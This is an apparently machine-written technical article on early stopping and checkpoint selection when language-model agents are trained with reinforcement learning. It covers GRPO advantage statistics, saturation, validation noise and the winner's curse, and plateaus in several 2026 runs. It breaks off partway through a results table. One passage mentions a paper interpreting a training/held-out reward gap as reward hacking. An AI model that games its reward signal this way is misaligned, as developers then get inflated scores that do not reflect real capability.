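# Early Stopping on Validation Accuracy in Reinforcement-Learning Training of Language-Model Agents, and When Further Gains Need Harder Environments

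## How early stopping works when an agent is trained by reinforcement learning

Early stopping means ending a model's training when its performance on held-out data, which is kept out of training, stops improving. It has been used with neural networks for decades, because a network that keeps fitting its training examples often gets worse on other data. Developers now also use it for language-model agents, which are language models that act over several turns by calling a tool or issuing a command, reading the result, and choosing the next step. Much of their training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

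An agent that trains on a fixed set of tasks typically improves for a while, then levels off or starts to do worse on tasks it has not seen. The developer can then stop and keep the best version of the model, or decide that the tasks have become too easy and replace them with harder ones. To choose, the developer needs to understand where the training signal comes from, why it fades, and how far to trust a score on held-out tasks.

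### From one task to a training signal

Suppose an agent handles customer service for an online shop. A customer reports that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a replacement to be sent to a new address. The agent looks up the order, checks that the lamp is in stock, changes the address, creates a shipment and declares the job done. A grader then compares the shop's database with the state the request should have produced, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. An agent that gets everything right except the address receives 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. The task, tools, database and grader together form the environment. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the customer's message to the reward.

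A single reward of 1 says little about whether the agent did better than usual. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm for language models, gets around this by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with each other. With G rollouts and rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where m is the average of the G rewards and s is their standard deviation.

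The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in a rollout if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Suppose that seven of eight rollouts replace the lamp correctly and one ships it to the old address. The mean reward is 0.875 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354, so each success gets an advantage of +0.35 and the failure gets −2.47, which makes the update push much harder against the failure than toward any one success.

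If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (Tian, Tang and Wu, 2026), for example, only subtracts the group mean. This changes the size of the advantages, but the model still learns only from mixed groups, which have at least one success and at least one failure.

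Uniform groups also shrink the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the update. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, point out that the loss is an average over all rollouts in a batch, so a rollout with zero advantage adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor. If half the batch has zero advantage, the gradient is half what the informative rollouts would have produced alone. They abandoned some groups midway when the rollouts looked too alike, which cut the share of zero-advantage rollouts from about 40% to about 28% and made the measured gradient 1.16 times as large.

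### Why a mastered task set stops teaching

How often a group comes out mixed depends on how hard the task is for the current model. Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds in one attempt, and treat the G rollouts as independent. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The two events exclude each other, so

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

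For groups of eight, the chance of a mixed group is 0.99 at p = 0.5, where both subtracted terms are 1/256. At p = 0.95, the chance of eight straight successes is 0.66, so the chance of a mixed group falls to 0.34. At p = 0.99, it falls to 0.08.

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 16 | Rollouts per mixed group, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 |
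| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 104 |

When an agent's success rate on a task rises from 50% to 75%, the task loses little of its training signal, but a rise from 95% to 99% removes about three quarters of the signal that remained. Larger groups don't solve this. At p = 0.99, doubling the group size to sixteen nearly doubles the chance of a mixed group, but each group also needs twice as many rollouts, so it still takes more than a hundred rollouts to get a mixed group. The formula is symmetric, so a task that the agent solves 5% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 95% of the time. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) describes the curve for G = 8 as a wide ridge, with the chance of a mixed group above one half from about p = 0.08 to p = 0.92 and falling steeply at both edges.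 *PATS* (2026) derives that the peak is at exactly one half, but cautions that real tasks vary too much to make a 50% success rate a rule for every task.

An average success rate can hide that variation between tasks. If the average is 50%, the agent might solve every task about half the time, which is close to ideal for training, or always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, which is useless. Real task sets lie in between. Zhai and Wang sampled 100 groups of eight attempts from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Every attempt failed in 25 groups, every attempt succeeded in 14, and the other 61 had mixed results.

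*Credit Where It Matters* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar count for agents that work in a computer terminal, with four attempts at each of 1,376 tasks. A model with 9 billion parameters failed all four attempts on 639 tasks and passed all four on 200, so 61% of the groups carried no training signal. The share was similar for a 27-billion-parameter model, at 57%, but that model failed all four attempts on only 279 tasks and passed all four on 501. The smaller model might still improve enough to get a signal from many of its uninformative tasks, while the larger model already passes most of its uninformative tasks on every attempt.

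Uniform groups, in which every answer receives the same reward, become more common as a model trains. In a GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports uniform groups in 53.6% of steps early on and 61.8% late. Once nearly every group is all-correct, the task set is saturated, and further training on it provides almost no learning signal.

The little signal that remains is also less reliable. Suppose the agent has mastered a task but the grader misjudges 5% of rollouts at random. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) applies the same formula to this case and finds that 34% of groups of eight look mixed, and that a correct rollout the grader wrongly failed gets the full −2.47. The rewards look the same as they would if the agent really failed 5% of the time. As real failures disappear and the grader's error rate stays the same, grading mistakes make up a growing share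 of what the model learns from. This is one reason to use environments that get harder as the model improves.

### Stopping, and choosing what to keep

The rule for when to stop comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. *Early Stopping* (Prechelt, 1998) describes the textbook version. The practitioner splits the data into a training set and a validation set, trains the model on the training set, and measures its error on the validation set every few passes through the training data. Training stops as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check, and the practitioner restores the weights from that previous check.

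Prechelt argued that real validation curves are too bumpy for training to stop at the first rise in error. One of his curves had 16 local minima before serious overfitting began at about pass 400, and stopping at the first rise would have missed the best of them, at pass 205. He therefore compared more tolerant criteria, including one that stops only after the error has risen over several successive checks. The modern patience window is similar, but it compares each check with the best score so far and stops training after a chosen number of checks in a row, k, without improvement on that score. Over 1,296 training runs, Prechelt found that slower criteria gave results about 4% better on average but made training take about four times as long.

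For agents, the validation measure is usually validation accuracy, the success rate on held-out tasks, and the patience often has to be long. In reinforcement learning, the training data changes as the model changes, and performance can collapse and then recover. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), which concerns agents that are not language models, sets a window of 50 successive evaluations because performance in preliminary runs sometimes collapsed for several thousand episodes before recovering to a new peak.

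Such patience takes a lot of computation with language models, because evaluation requires more rollouts, and rollouts took about 95% of the running time in Zhai and Wang's experiments. Another family of rules needs less computation because it stops training when the training reward levels off, as *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training* (Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta, 2026) proposes.

Checkpoint selection is a different procedure, although people often call it early stopping. The developer trains to the end of the budget, saves copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way, and keeps the one with the best validation score. This saves no training compute, but it cannot miss a late recovery because the developer chooses after seeing the whole validation curve. The two procedures overlap in practice, because a developer who stops a run early normally also keeps its best checkpoint rather than its last.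 In papers on agents, "early stopping" can also mean cutting off a single rollout whose outcome already looks settled. Zhai and Wang's method does this and does not affect when training ends.

Li and colleagues selected a checkpoint carefully in their October 2026 paper on terminal agents. From the SETA task collection, they kept the 537 tasks on which the starting model had mixed results, using 483 for training and 54 for validation. Training ran for 150 updates, each on four tasks with eight rollouts per task. They evaluated checkpoints periodically on the validation tasks, kept the one with the highest success rate, and only then ran it on Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of terminal tasks that they had not used to select it.

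Under plain GRPO, the 9-billion-parameter model's training reward rose and then lost much of the gain, so there was a decline for early stopping to catch. The gradient was exactly zero on 43 of the last 45 updates. Because the loss contained only the GRPO term, this almost certainly means that none of the groups in those batches was mixed. Since the reward had dropped by then, it is more likely that the model kept failing than that it had run out of things to learn. The gradient would be zero in either case, so a developer has to check the reward to decide whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint because the model has collapsed or move to harder tasks because it has mastered the current ones.

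The GRPO checkpoint selected in the SETA run nevertheless did worse on the benchmark than the model from which reinforcement learning started. It solved 11.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 15.3% for the starting model, and 11.0% of version 2.1, compared with 16.5%. With a second collection of training tasks, TMAX, the same procedure improved on its starting model by 0.9 points on version 2.0 and 7.3 points on version 2.1. Li and colleagues do not investigate the difference. Two features of the SETA run might explain its worse result: it used only 54 validation tasks, and it limited training rollouts to 10 steps, whereas the benchmark allowed 56. If the step limit was the cause, validation on tasks from the same collection is unlikely to have revealed it.

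### Four sets of tasks

A clean experiment therefore needs a training set, a validation set and two test sets. In the shop example, the training set might be a thousand customer requests from a generator program. The validation set is a few hundred other requests from the same generator, which the developer uses to decide when to stop or which checkpoint to keep. The in-distribution test set also comes from the generator, but nobody looks at it until every choice is final. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set differs from the training data. It might use an airline's booking system instead of the shop, the same shop with unfamiliar tools, or requests that take thirty steps when training requests took five.

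The validation set and the in-distribution test set differ only in how the developer uses them, while the OOD set measures whether the agent has learned something that carries over to a different environment. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example that uses all four sets. It trains an agent to repair machine-learning code into which another model has inserted bugs. It chooses checkpoints by their validation score on held-out bugs of the relevant difficulty, then tests the chosen checkpoints on a separate benchmark of similarly damaged code and on two general programming benchmarks that share nothing with the training data.

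Before language-model agents existed, experiments on Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games released in 2019, showed clearly why held-out tasks are necessary. A program generates the levels of each game, so an experimenter can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on another. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. With small sets, the agents overfitted badly in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones.

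In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave the agent a fixed sequence of levels, where it had to finish each level to unlock the next. Researchers had long trained agents on Atari games in a similar way. In most of the games, the agents became competent over the first several levels, but Cobbe and colleagues call this "an illusion of meaningful progress". When they introduced random levels at test time, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

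Those agents were small networks trained from scratch on pixels, so the figure of 10,000 levels does not transfer to a language model pretrained on much of the internet. Because the test levels came from the same generators as the training levels, Procgen is evidence that a validation set of new tasks from the same environment detects memorisation, the failure early stopping was designed for. It provides no evidence about whether such a set also detects problems in a different environment.

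### How noise flatters the best checkpoint

Validation accuracy is only an estimate of an agent's success rate, even in the environment the validation tasks come from, because it is measured on a finite number of tasks. If an agent's true success rate is p and it attempts n independent tasks once each, the standard error of the measured rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For 276 tasks and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a measured score from 44% to 56% would be unremarkable. For 54 tasks, the size of Li and colleagues' smallest validation sets, it is nearly 7 points if the agent attempts each task once.

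When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest of many noisy scores, that score tends to overstate the checkpoint's true success rate. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 3 points. The highest score will be about 54.6% on average, or roughly 1.5 standard errors above the true rate. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, and it grows as the developer compares more checkpoints.

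The checkpoints' errors are not independent, though. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, note that checkpoints from one base model often succeed and fail on the same tasks. A validation set that happens to contain many easy tasks raises all their scores, which gives none of them an advantage over the others. If any two of the ten checkpoints disagree on a fifth of the tasks, equally often in each direction, their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is then 2.7 points, compared with 4.3 if the errors were independent, and the expected inflation of the winner's score falls from 4.6 points to about 2.9.

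Scoring every checkpoint on the same tasks is the right way to compare them, but it cannot reveal error that they all share. If the validation set is easy, the whole accuracy curve is too high, yet the comparison between checkpoints still looks normal.

Noise in validation scores can also make a patience window end training too early or too late. If an early score is high by luck, the agent may need several points of real improvement to beat it, and the window can expire while the agent is still learning. Training can also run too long, because an agent that has stopped improving will still occasionally reach a new best score by chance, which restarts the window. Using more validation tasks, or several attempts at each, reduces both problems but requires more rollouts.

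The standard remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and report its accuracy on a fresh set that had no influence on the choice. Any luck that raised the chosen checkpoint's score on the first set does not carry over to the second. Tian and colleagues, who train a model to write drawing code that reproduces an image, split their 1,095 evaluation examples this way, using 150 to pick a checkpoint and 945 for the final measurement. They picked the checkpoint after iteration 100 of 125. At their reported first-attempt success rate of 92.7%, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points on the larger set and would have been about 2 on the smaller.

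Where tasks are too scarce for that, a developer can repeatedly split one pool of tasks in two, select a checkpoint on one part, score it on the other, and average the scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops this method for choosing among prompts, which raises the same statistical problem. It finds that the winner's score on the tasks used to select it can be optimistic enough to change which system looks worth deploying.

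A fresh set also does not remove differences between training runs. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a GRPO baseline trained on customer-service tasks from the τ²-Bench benchmark and scored on the benchmark's test tasks. Three runs that differed only in random seed averaged 35.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. A gain of two or three points in one run might therefore not appear in the next, even if it was measured accurately.

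Chen and Li consider the case where training resumes from a selected checkpoint, for instance on harder tasks. The old checkpoint's validation score is probably inflated, since the developer picked the checkpoint for its high score. If the new model is scored on the same tasks, its improvement therefore tends to look smaller than it is. They prove that, with pass-or-fail scores, a suitable one-sided test on the reused tasks keeps the risk of approving a worthless update at the test's stated level, however strongly the checkpoints' errors are correlated. The guarantee requires the developer to have fixed the recipe for the new training before seeing the validation scores. A developer who saves twenty new checkpoints and picks the best on those same tasks needs fresh tasks for the test, because the reused tasks have then been used for selection twice.

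## Stopping when the curve goes flat

Ghosh and colleagues advise stopping when the training reward levels off. They base this on four runs on mathematics problems, in which reward climbed quickly and then flattened within one epoch (one pass through the training problems). But during the training of a terminal agent called T1, the score on held-out tasks barely moved for fifty updates and then rose by about seven percentage points.

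### Four runs that flattened early

Ghosh and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion. To save computing resources, they stored the weights at reduced precision and trained only a small set of added parameters. The models answered each problem in a single turn, without tools, so they were not agents.

All four reward curves rose slowly over the first 10% of training, steeply between 10% and 20%, and very little after that. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the slow start to a shortage of good answers to learn from, and the plateau to uniform groups. They found that 70–80% of the total gain came before the plateau, and they advise stopping after 70–80% of one epoch.

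Their stopping rule compares the reward gained over the last k updates with the gain since the start:

$$\frac{E[r_t] - E[r_{t-k}]}{E[r_t] - E[r_1]} \le \delta$$

Here E[r_t] is the average reward at update t, and δ is a small threshold that the developer chooses. Suppose the average reward was 0.30 at the start, 0.68 one window ago and 0.70 now. The last window accounts for 0.02 of the total gain of 0.40, so the ratio is 0.05. The run stops if δ is 0.05 but continues if δ is 0.02. Because the rule divides by the gain so far, the same threshold works whether the reward runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 20.

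The averages have to cover many updates. If an update uses 64 pass-or-fail rollouts and the model succeeds 70% of the time, the mean reward of one batch has a standard error of about 0.06, three times the rise of 0.02 in the example. The rule is also unreliable near the start, when the gain in the denominator is close to zero. A reward that goes from 0.300 to 0.305 and back to 0.302 gives a ratio of −1.5, which satisfies any threshold, so the developer also needs to set a minimum run length. Ghosh and colleagues give no values for k or δ and do not report comparing a run stopped by the rule with a full run.

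### A plateau at 0.2 and advice to stop at 0.8

A simple curve shows why it could make sense to stop three quarters of the way through the epoch even if the plateau starts a fifth of the way through. Suppose reward approaches a ceiling exponentially, and 75% of the gain comes in the first fifth of the epoch. The gap to the ceiling then halves every tenth of the epoch. The table gives the ratio in the stopping rule for a window of one tenth.

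| Share of the epoch completed | Share of the gain made | Ratio in the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 88% | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 94% | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 0.032 |
| 0.6 | 98% | 0.016 |
| 0.7 | 99% | 0.008 |

If we check after every tenth of the epoch, this run stops halfway through with δ = 0.05 and 70% of the way through with δ = 0.01. The advice to train for 70–80% of an epoch therefore corresponds to a strict threshold, which gives up less than 1% of the gain but saves only 20–30% of the computation. Stopping when the plateau begins would give up a quarter of the gain but save 80% of the computation.

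Ghosh and colleagues do not set out this trade-off, and their advice may instead come from an error in an earlier version of the same work, *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* by Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025). In the body of that paper, they recommend stopping at 0.2 or 0.3 because nearly 80% of training adds little. In the abstract, they write that training beyond roughly 80% of an epoch adds little. They may have confused the share of training that a developer could skip with the share to complete.

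The fitted formula doesn't settle the question. Ghosh and colleagues describe their curves as sigmoid, or S-shaped, but the formula they propose is

$$R(t, M) = R_{\text{steady}}\left(1 - e^{-t/M^{0.3}}\right)$$

where M is the size of the model. This is a saturating exponential, which is steepest at the very first update and so has no slow phase. It does look S-shaped on a logarithmic time axis, which they use when they compare the models, but that cannot account for a slow start on an ordinary axis. Nimmaturi and colleagues had fitted a true S-shaped curve, a logistic function with its midpoint at 0.1. That function completes about 98% of its rise by 0.2, in which case stopping at 0.2 or 0.3 would lose almost nothing.

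A follow-up paper corrects the formula. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, note that the exponential cannot represent the slow start and replace it with

$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1 + \omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}$$

Here R₀ is the starting reward, R∞ is the plateau, and ω sets the speed. The curve starts with zero slope and is steepest at t = 1/ω, partly because momentum in the optimizer carries some of each update over into the next, so learning takes time to pick up speed. The formula explained at least 91% of the variance in training reward for three models trained on grade-school mathematics. But it was fitted to whole training curves, which is easier than forecasting a plateau from the first part of a run.

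### Training reward in place of validation accuracy

During the first epoch, the model attempts each problem before training on it, so the average training reward is close to an in-distribution validation score. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on every problem, and reward can rise because the model remembers the answers.

Watching the training reward also avoids using the benchmark to decide when to stop. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses training reward to set the length of its text-to-SQL runs, to avoid overfitting to the single benchmark for that task. In these runs, a model turns questions into database queries, and the reward stopped improving only around the tenth epoch. For mathematics, the paper uses the average score on several benchmarks, which kept rising for about 600 updates, or three epochs. Stopping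 after 70–80% of an epoch would have ended that run near update 150. The right stopping point evidently varies a lot between runs, even on mathematics.

Training reward is also only as reliable as the labels it is computed from. When the training labels in the mathematics experiment were all noise, the model's benchmark average peaked around update 200 and then fell. A reward computed from those labels measures agreement with noise, so it could keep rising or stay flat while the model gets worse at mathematics.

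*Predictable GRPO* directly compares training reward with held-out reward, measuring how far each had moved from its starting value toward its fitted plateau. With groups of four rollouts, held-out reward lagged behind training reward throughout training in two of the three models, so stopping when training reward flattened would have missed some of the held-out improvement. The evidence is rough, because the researchers evaluated only every 100 updates and the fits to held-out reward were poor for those two models. They interpret the lag as reward hacking, in which a model exploits features of the training signal that do not transfer, but ordinary overfitting during two epochs could produce the same pattern. With groups of sixteen, the two rewards moved more closely together.

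Ghosh and colleagues report no validation accuracy for the original four runs. Their evidence supports the claim that further training would have added little reward, but it doesn't show whether the models would have improved on new problems.

### A terminal agent that improved after a plateau

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 15,000 terminal tasks, many of them built by repeatedly extending shorter ones. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. PPO compares each rollout with that prediction, while GRPO compares it with other rollouts of the same task. All 512 rollouts in an update could therefore come from different tasks. The reward was the number of automatic checks the agent passed, divided by 20, so the agent received some reward for partial progress.

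The model was tested every ten updates on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, none of which appeared in training. It solved 49.4% of them before reinforcement learning and 56.2% after ten updates. Its score stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% from update 20 to update 60, then reached 61.8% at update 70 and 64.0% at update 110.

A patience window would not have worked well on this curve. Each of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of tasks: 50 at update 10, between 49 and 51 over the flat stretch, 55 at update 70, and 57 at update 110. Between updates 20 and 60, the run could have set at most one new best, by going from 50 tasks to 51. The table shows the result of each patience setting, depending on when that new best came.

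| Checks without a new best | When training ends | Score of the checkpoint kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Update 30, 40 or 50 | 56.2% or 57.3% |
| 3 | Update 40, 50 or 60, unless the new best came at update 40 | 56.2% or 57.3%; at least 61.8% in the exception |
| 4 | Update 50 or 60 if the new best came at update 60 or 20; otherwise update 110 | 56.2% or 57.3%; otherwise 64.0% |
| 5 | Update 110 | 64.0% |

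A patience of two checks would always have ended the run during the flat stretch, giving up 6.7 or 7.8 points, about half of the gain from reinforcement learning. Only a patience of five was certain to reach the best checkpoint. Since each update took nearly an hour, this meant being willing to train for about two days without visible improvement.

The advice from the mathematics runs would not have done better. With 512 tasks per update, one epoch of T1's training took about 29 updates, so stopping at 70–80% of an epoch would have ended the run between updates 20 and 24, early in the flat stretch. The reward rule would have stopped it later. T1's training reward rose from 0.250 to about 0.345 over the first 50 updates, then stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 for the remaining 60. With δ = 0.05, the rule counts a rise of up to about 0.005 per window as flat at that point, so it would probably have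 ended the run soon after update 60 and missed at least the final improvement. Ghosh and colleagues do list tool use and long tasks as future work.

Some of T1's late rise may not be real. Yang and colleagues report their main result on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same benchmark that produced the curve. The 64.0% is the highest of about eleven scores, and it probably overstates that checkpoint's true success rate for the reasons given earlier. *Autorubric* (2026) similarly reports the best of ten checkpoints, but describes the repeated validation scores as "descriptive rather than independent confirmation". In that experiment, the validation score peaked at 0.795 at update 25 and fell to 0.629 by update 45.

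T1 also improved on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, a separate set of 46 harder tasks that gives partial credit. Its average score was 23.6 before reinforcement learning, 25.5 at update 70, and 27.9 for the final model. The late gain is therefore unlikely to be just a lucky score on one benchmark, although 46 tasks are too few to measure its size well.

### A run that had not flattened

A model can make most of its gains early in training and still improve noticeably later. *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for iCoder-27B, which writes hardware designs and programs for graphics processors. From update 20 to update 160, its mean reward rose from 0.295 to 0.446, and its average pass rate across six sets of validation tasks rose from 45.8% to 54.3%. Roughly the first hundred updates produced 59% of the validation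 gain, and the rest added about 3.5 percentage points.

Reward then rose to 0.473 at update 200. Measured from update 20, the total gain was 0.178, and the last 40 updates contributed 0.027 of it, a ratio of 0.15. With a stopping threshold of 0.05, the run would have continued.

The average also hid differences between tasks. On ArchXBench, a benchmark of hardware designs, the model made all of its gain in roughly the first hundred updates, so a developer interested only in that benchmark could have stopped much earlier. On KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, a quarter of the gain came after that point. The training program also shifted toward harder tasks as the model improved, which tends to hold down the average reward, so reward can stay flat while the model gets better.

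### What a flat curve can mean

The most familiar explanation for a flat curve is saturation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, argues that a plateau near a sensible accuracy usually means the run has succeeded, and that changing the settings to raise accuracy further mostly adds noise. It recommends checking the rewards within each group. If they became uniform early in training, the signal collapsed. If they still vary but the average reward has stopped rising, the guide concludes that the model has reached its ceiling.

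The second conclusion is too strong. Mixed groups still produce a training signal, and something other than a ceiling may be keeping the model from using it, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Many developers lower the learning rate toward zero along a cosine curve, so the model stops changing near the end of the schedule whether or not it has more to learn. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traces an early plateau to this decay. When training resumed from the plateau for 2,000 updates at a constant learning rate, accuracy under a lenient grader rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the share of answers in the required format rose from 10.8% to 98.3%.

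A cosine learning-rate schedule could also affect the advice to stop after 70–80% of an epoch. If the schedule spans the whole epoch and ends at zero, the learning rate falls from about 90% of its initial value at 20% of the epoch to about 10% at 80%. This decay would help explain why so little happens after 80%, but not why a plateau begins at 20%. Ghosh and colleagues do not report which schedule they used.

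Noise can also make a curve look flat by hiding a small rise. Before settling on PPO, Yang, Shi and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks with GRPO. The reward showed no trend, and the model solved 46 of the 89 benchmark tasks at both update 10 and update 20. They attribute this to uniform groups and the small number of distinct tasks in each update. They may be right, but two equal scores are weak evidence that the run failed, because the successful PPO run was also flat from update 20 to update 60.

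The agent's behaviour can also change in ways the plotted measure does not capture. T1's training reward counted individual checks, while the benchmark counted only fully solved tasks. An agent that passes three of the four checks on each of two tasks solves neither. If it instead passes all four on one task and two on the other, it still earns credit for six checks but solves one task. Yang, Shi and colleagues suggest that such a shift explains why the benchmark score rose while the reward stayed flat.

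That does not explain the earlier stretch when the benchmark score was flat too. Yang, Shi and colleagues point out that the late gains came when the critic's predictions were most accurate. But they also report that the critic was accurate from the first update, because they had trained it in advance, so it is unclear why the gains took so long. The timing better fits a change in the average number of tool calls per rollout, which roughly doubled from 10.4 to about 20.7 and levelled off only after update 60, just before the benchmark score jumped. The agent may have learned to take more steps before it learned to use them to finish tasks, though a single run cannot establish this.

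Longer rollouts don't reliably indicate progress either. In another of their runs, the summaries meant to preserve the agent's earlier work nearly always failed. The agent forgot what it had done and repeated it, and the average rollout grew from 22 turns to 30. A developer has to read some of the rollouts to tell whether an agent is persisting or just repeating work.

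## Training for many passes over the same problems

The T1 run reached its best score after fewer than four passes over its training tasks, but many reinforcement-learning runs make ten or twenty passes over a small set of problems. Most of the detailed evidence on such runs comes from models that answer a mathematics problem in one turn, without tools. The only agents discussed in this section were trained on demonstrations with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

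### Twenty passes over one training set

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic grader assigns the rewards. The model attempted each problem eight times per epoch. Each update covered 1,024 problems, so an epoch took about seven updates and all 20 epochs took 140.

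The success rate on training problems and validation accuracy rose together for the first five epochs. Validation accuracy was the first-attempt success rate on MATH-500, a set of 500 held-out problems from the same collection. After the fifth epoch, training success climbed from 68.69% to 77.06% while validation accuracy stayed near 72%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

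A score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the validation curve could look flat despite a small gain. But Chen and colleagues also ran 256 attempts per problem on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, and found almost no gain. Average first-attempt success was 37.3% at epoch 5 and 37.7% at epoch 20. The learning rate probably did not cause the plateau. It followed a cosine schedule, which is still at about 85% of its peak a quarter of the way through, and the model kept improving on its training problems.

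A patience window on validation accuracy would have worked well for this run, wasting only a few epochs. It would also have caught the decline in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). That work trained a model for about 13 epochs on tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether code meets its specification. Validation reward peaked at 0.581 at update 430 and ended at 0.539, while training reward reached 0.752. Validation was scored every five updates, so the peak was the best of at least 86 scores, and part of the later fall may only reflect a peak that was high by chance.

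### Solving a problem at least once

The validation accuracy in these runs is pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If the model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and the model solves one of them 60% of the time and the other 5% of the time. After more training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time.

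| Attempts allowed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 45% |
| 8 | 67% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 53% |

Someone who sees only one answer prefers the later model, while someone who can easily check many answers, for instance by running a program against its tests, prefers the earlier one. A developer who plans to continue training might also prefer the earlier model, because the later one would rarely get any signal from the second problem. At a success rate of 5%, a group of eight rollouts has a 34% chance of containing both successes and failures, but at 0.1% the chance is under 1%.

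Similarly, in the 20-epoch run, pass@1 on the two harder benchmarks rose by 0.4 points after epoch 5, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to sharpening. The more often the model samples a correct solution, the more often training reinforces it, so common solutions crowd out rarer ones. The model can then no longer solve problems that require a rare approach.

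They call training on a problem overtraining once it can no longer improve the measure the developer cares about. Overtraining sets in after about five epochs for pass@1, but most of it starts in the first epoch for pass@256. A problem with one success in eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 1/8. At that rate, the chance of failing all 256 attempts is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵, so the problem's estimated pass@256 is already almost 1. From the first epoch on, most updates went to problems with at least one success.

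One success in eight attempts is weak evidence that the model's success rate is 1/8, though. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time still has a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 on that problem is only 72%. Eight attempts can also underestimate the model, as Chen and colleagues point out. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it fails all eight attempts in two thirds of groups, even though its pass@256 is practically 100%. Eight attempts therefore only roughly separate problems on which the model still has room to improve from those on which it doesn't.

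Even so, the sorting was good enough to affect the results of an experiment. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on the harder benchmarks rose above the original model's. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the declines were larger at higher success rates.

They also tracked 265 held-out problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of them at least once. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems, but the evidence is weak because a rare success can turn up in one set of 256 attempts and not in another. By their calculation, a problem needs at least five successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only three of the 70 had that many.

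The losses are better established. By epoch 20, the model failed every attempt on 152 of the 711 problems that the original model had solved at least once. The original model had solved 32 of those at least five times.

### Keeping an earlier checkpoint, or skipping solved problems

The remedy that takes the least effort is to keep an earlier checkpoint. Chen and colleagues tried this on a run with a different algorithm, W-RF, which gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones to slow the sharpening. They also tested a new method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which combines W-RF with a rule for skipping solved problems. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

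| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
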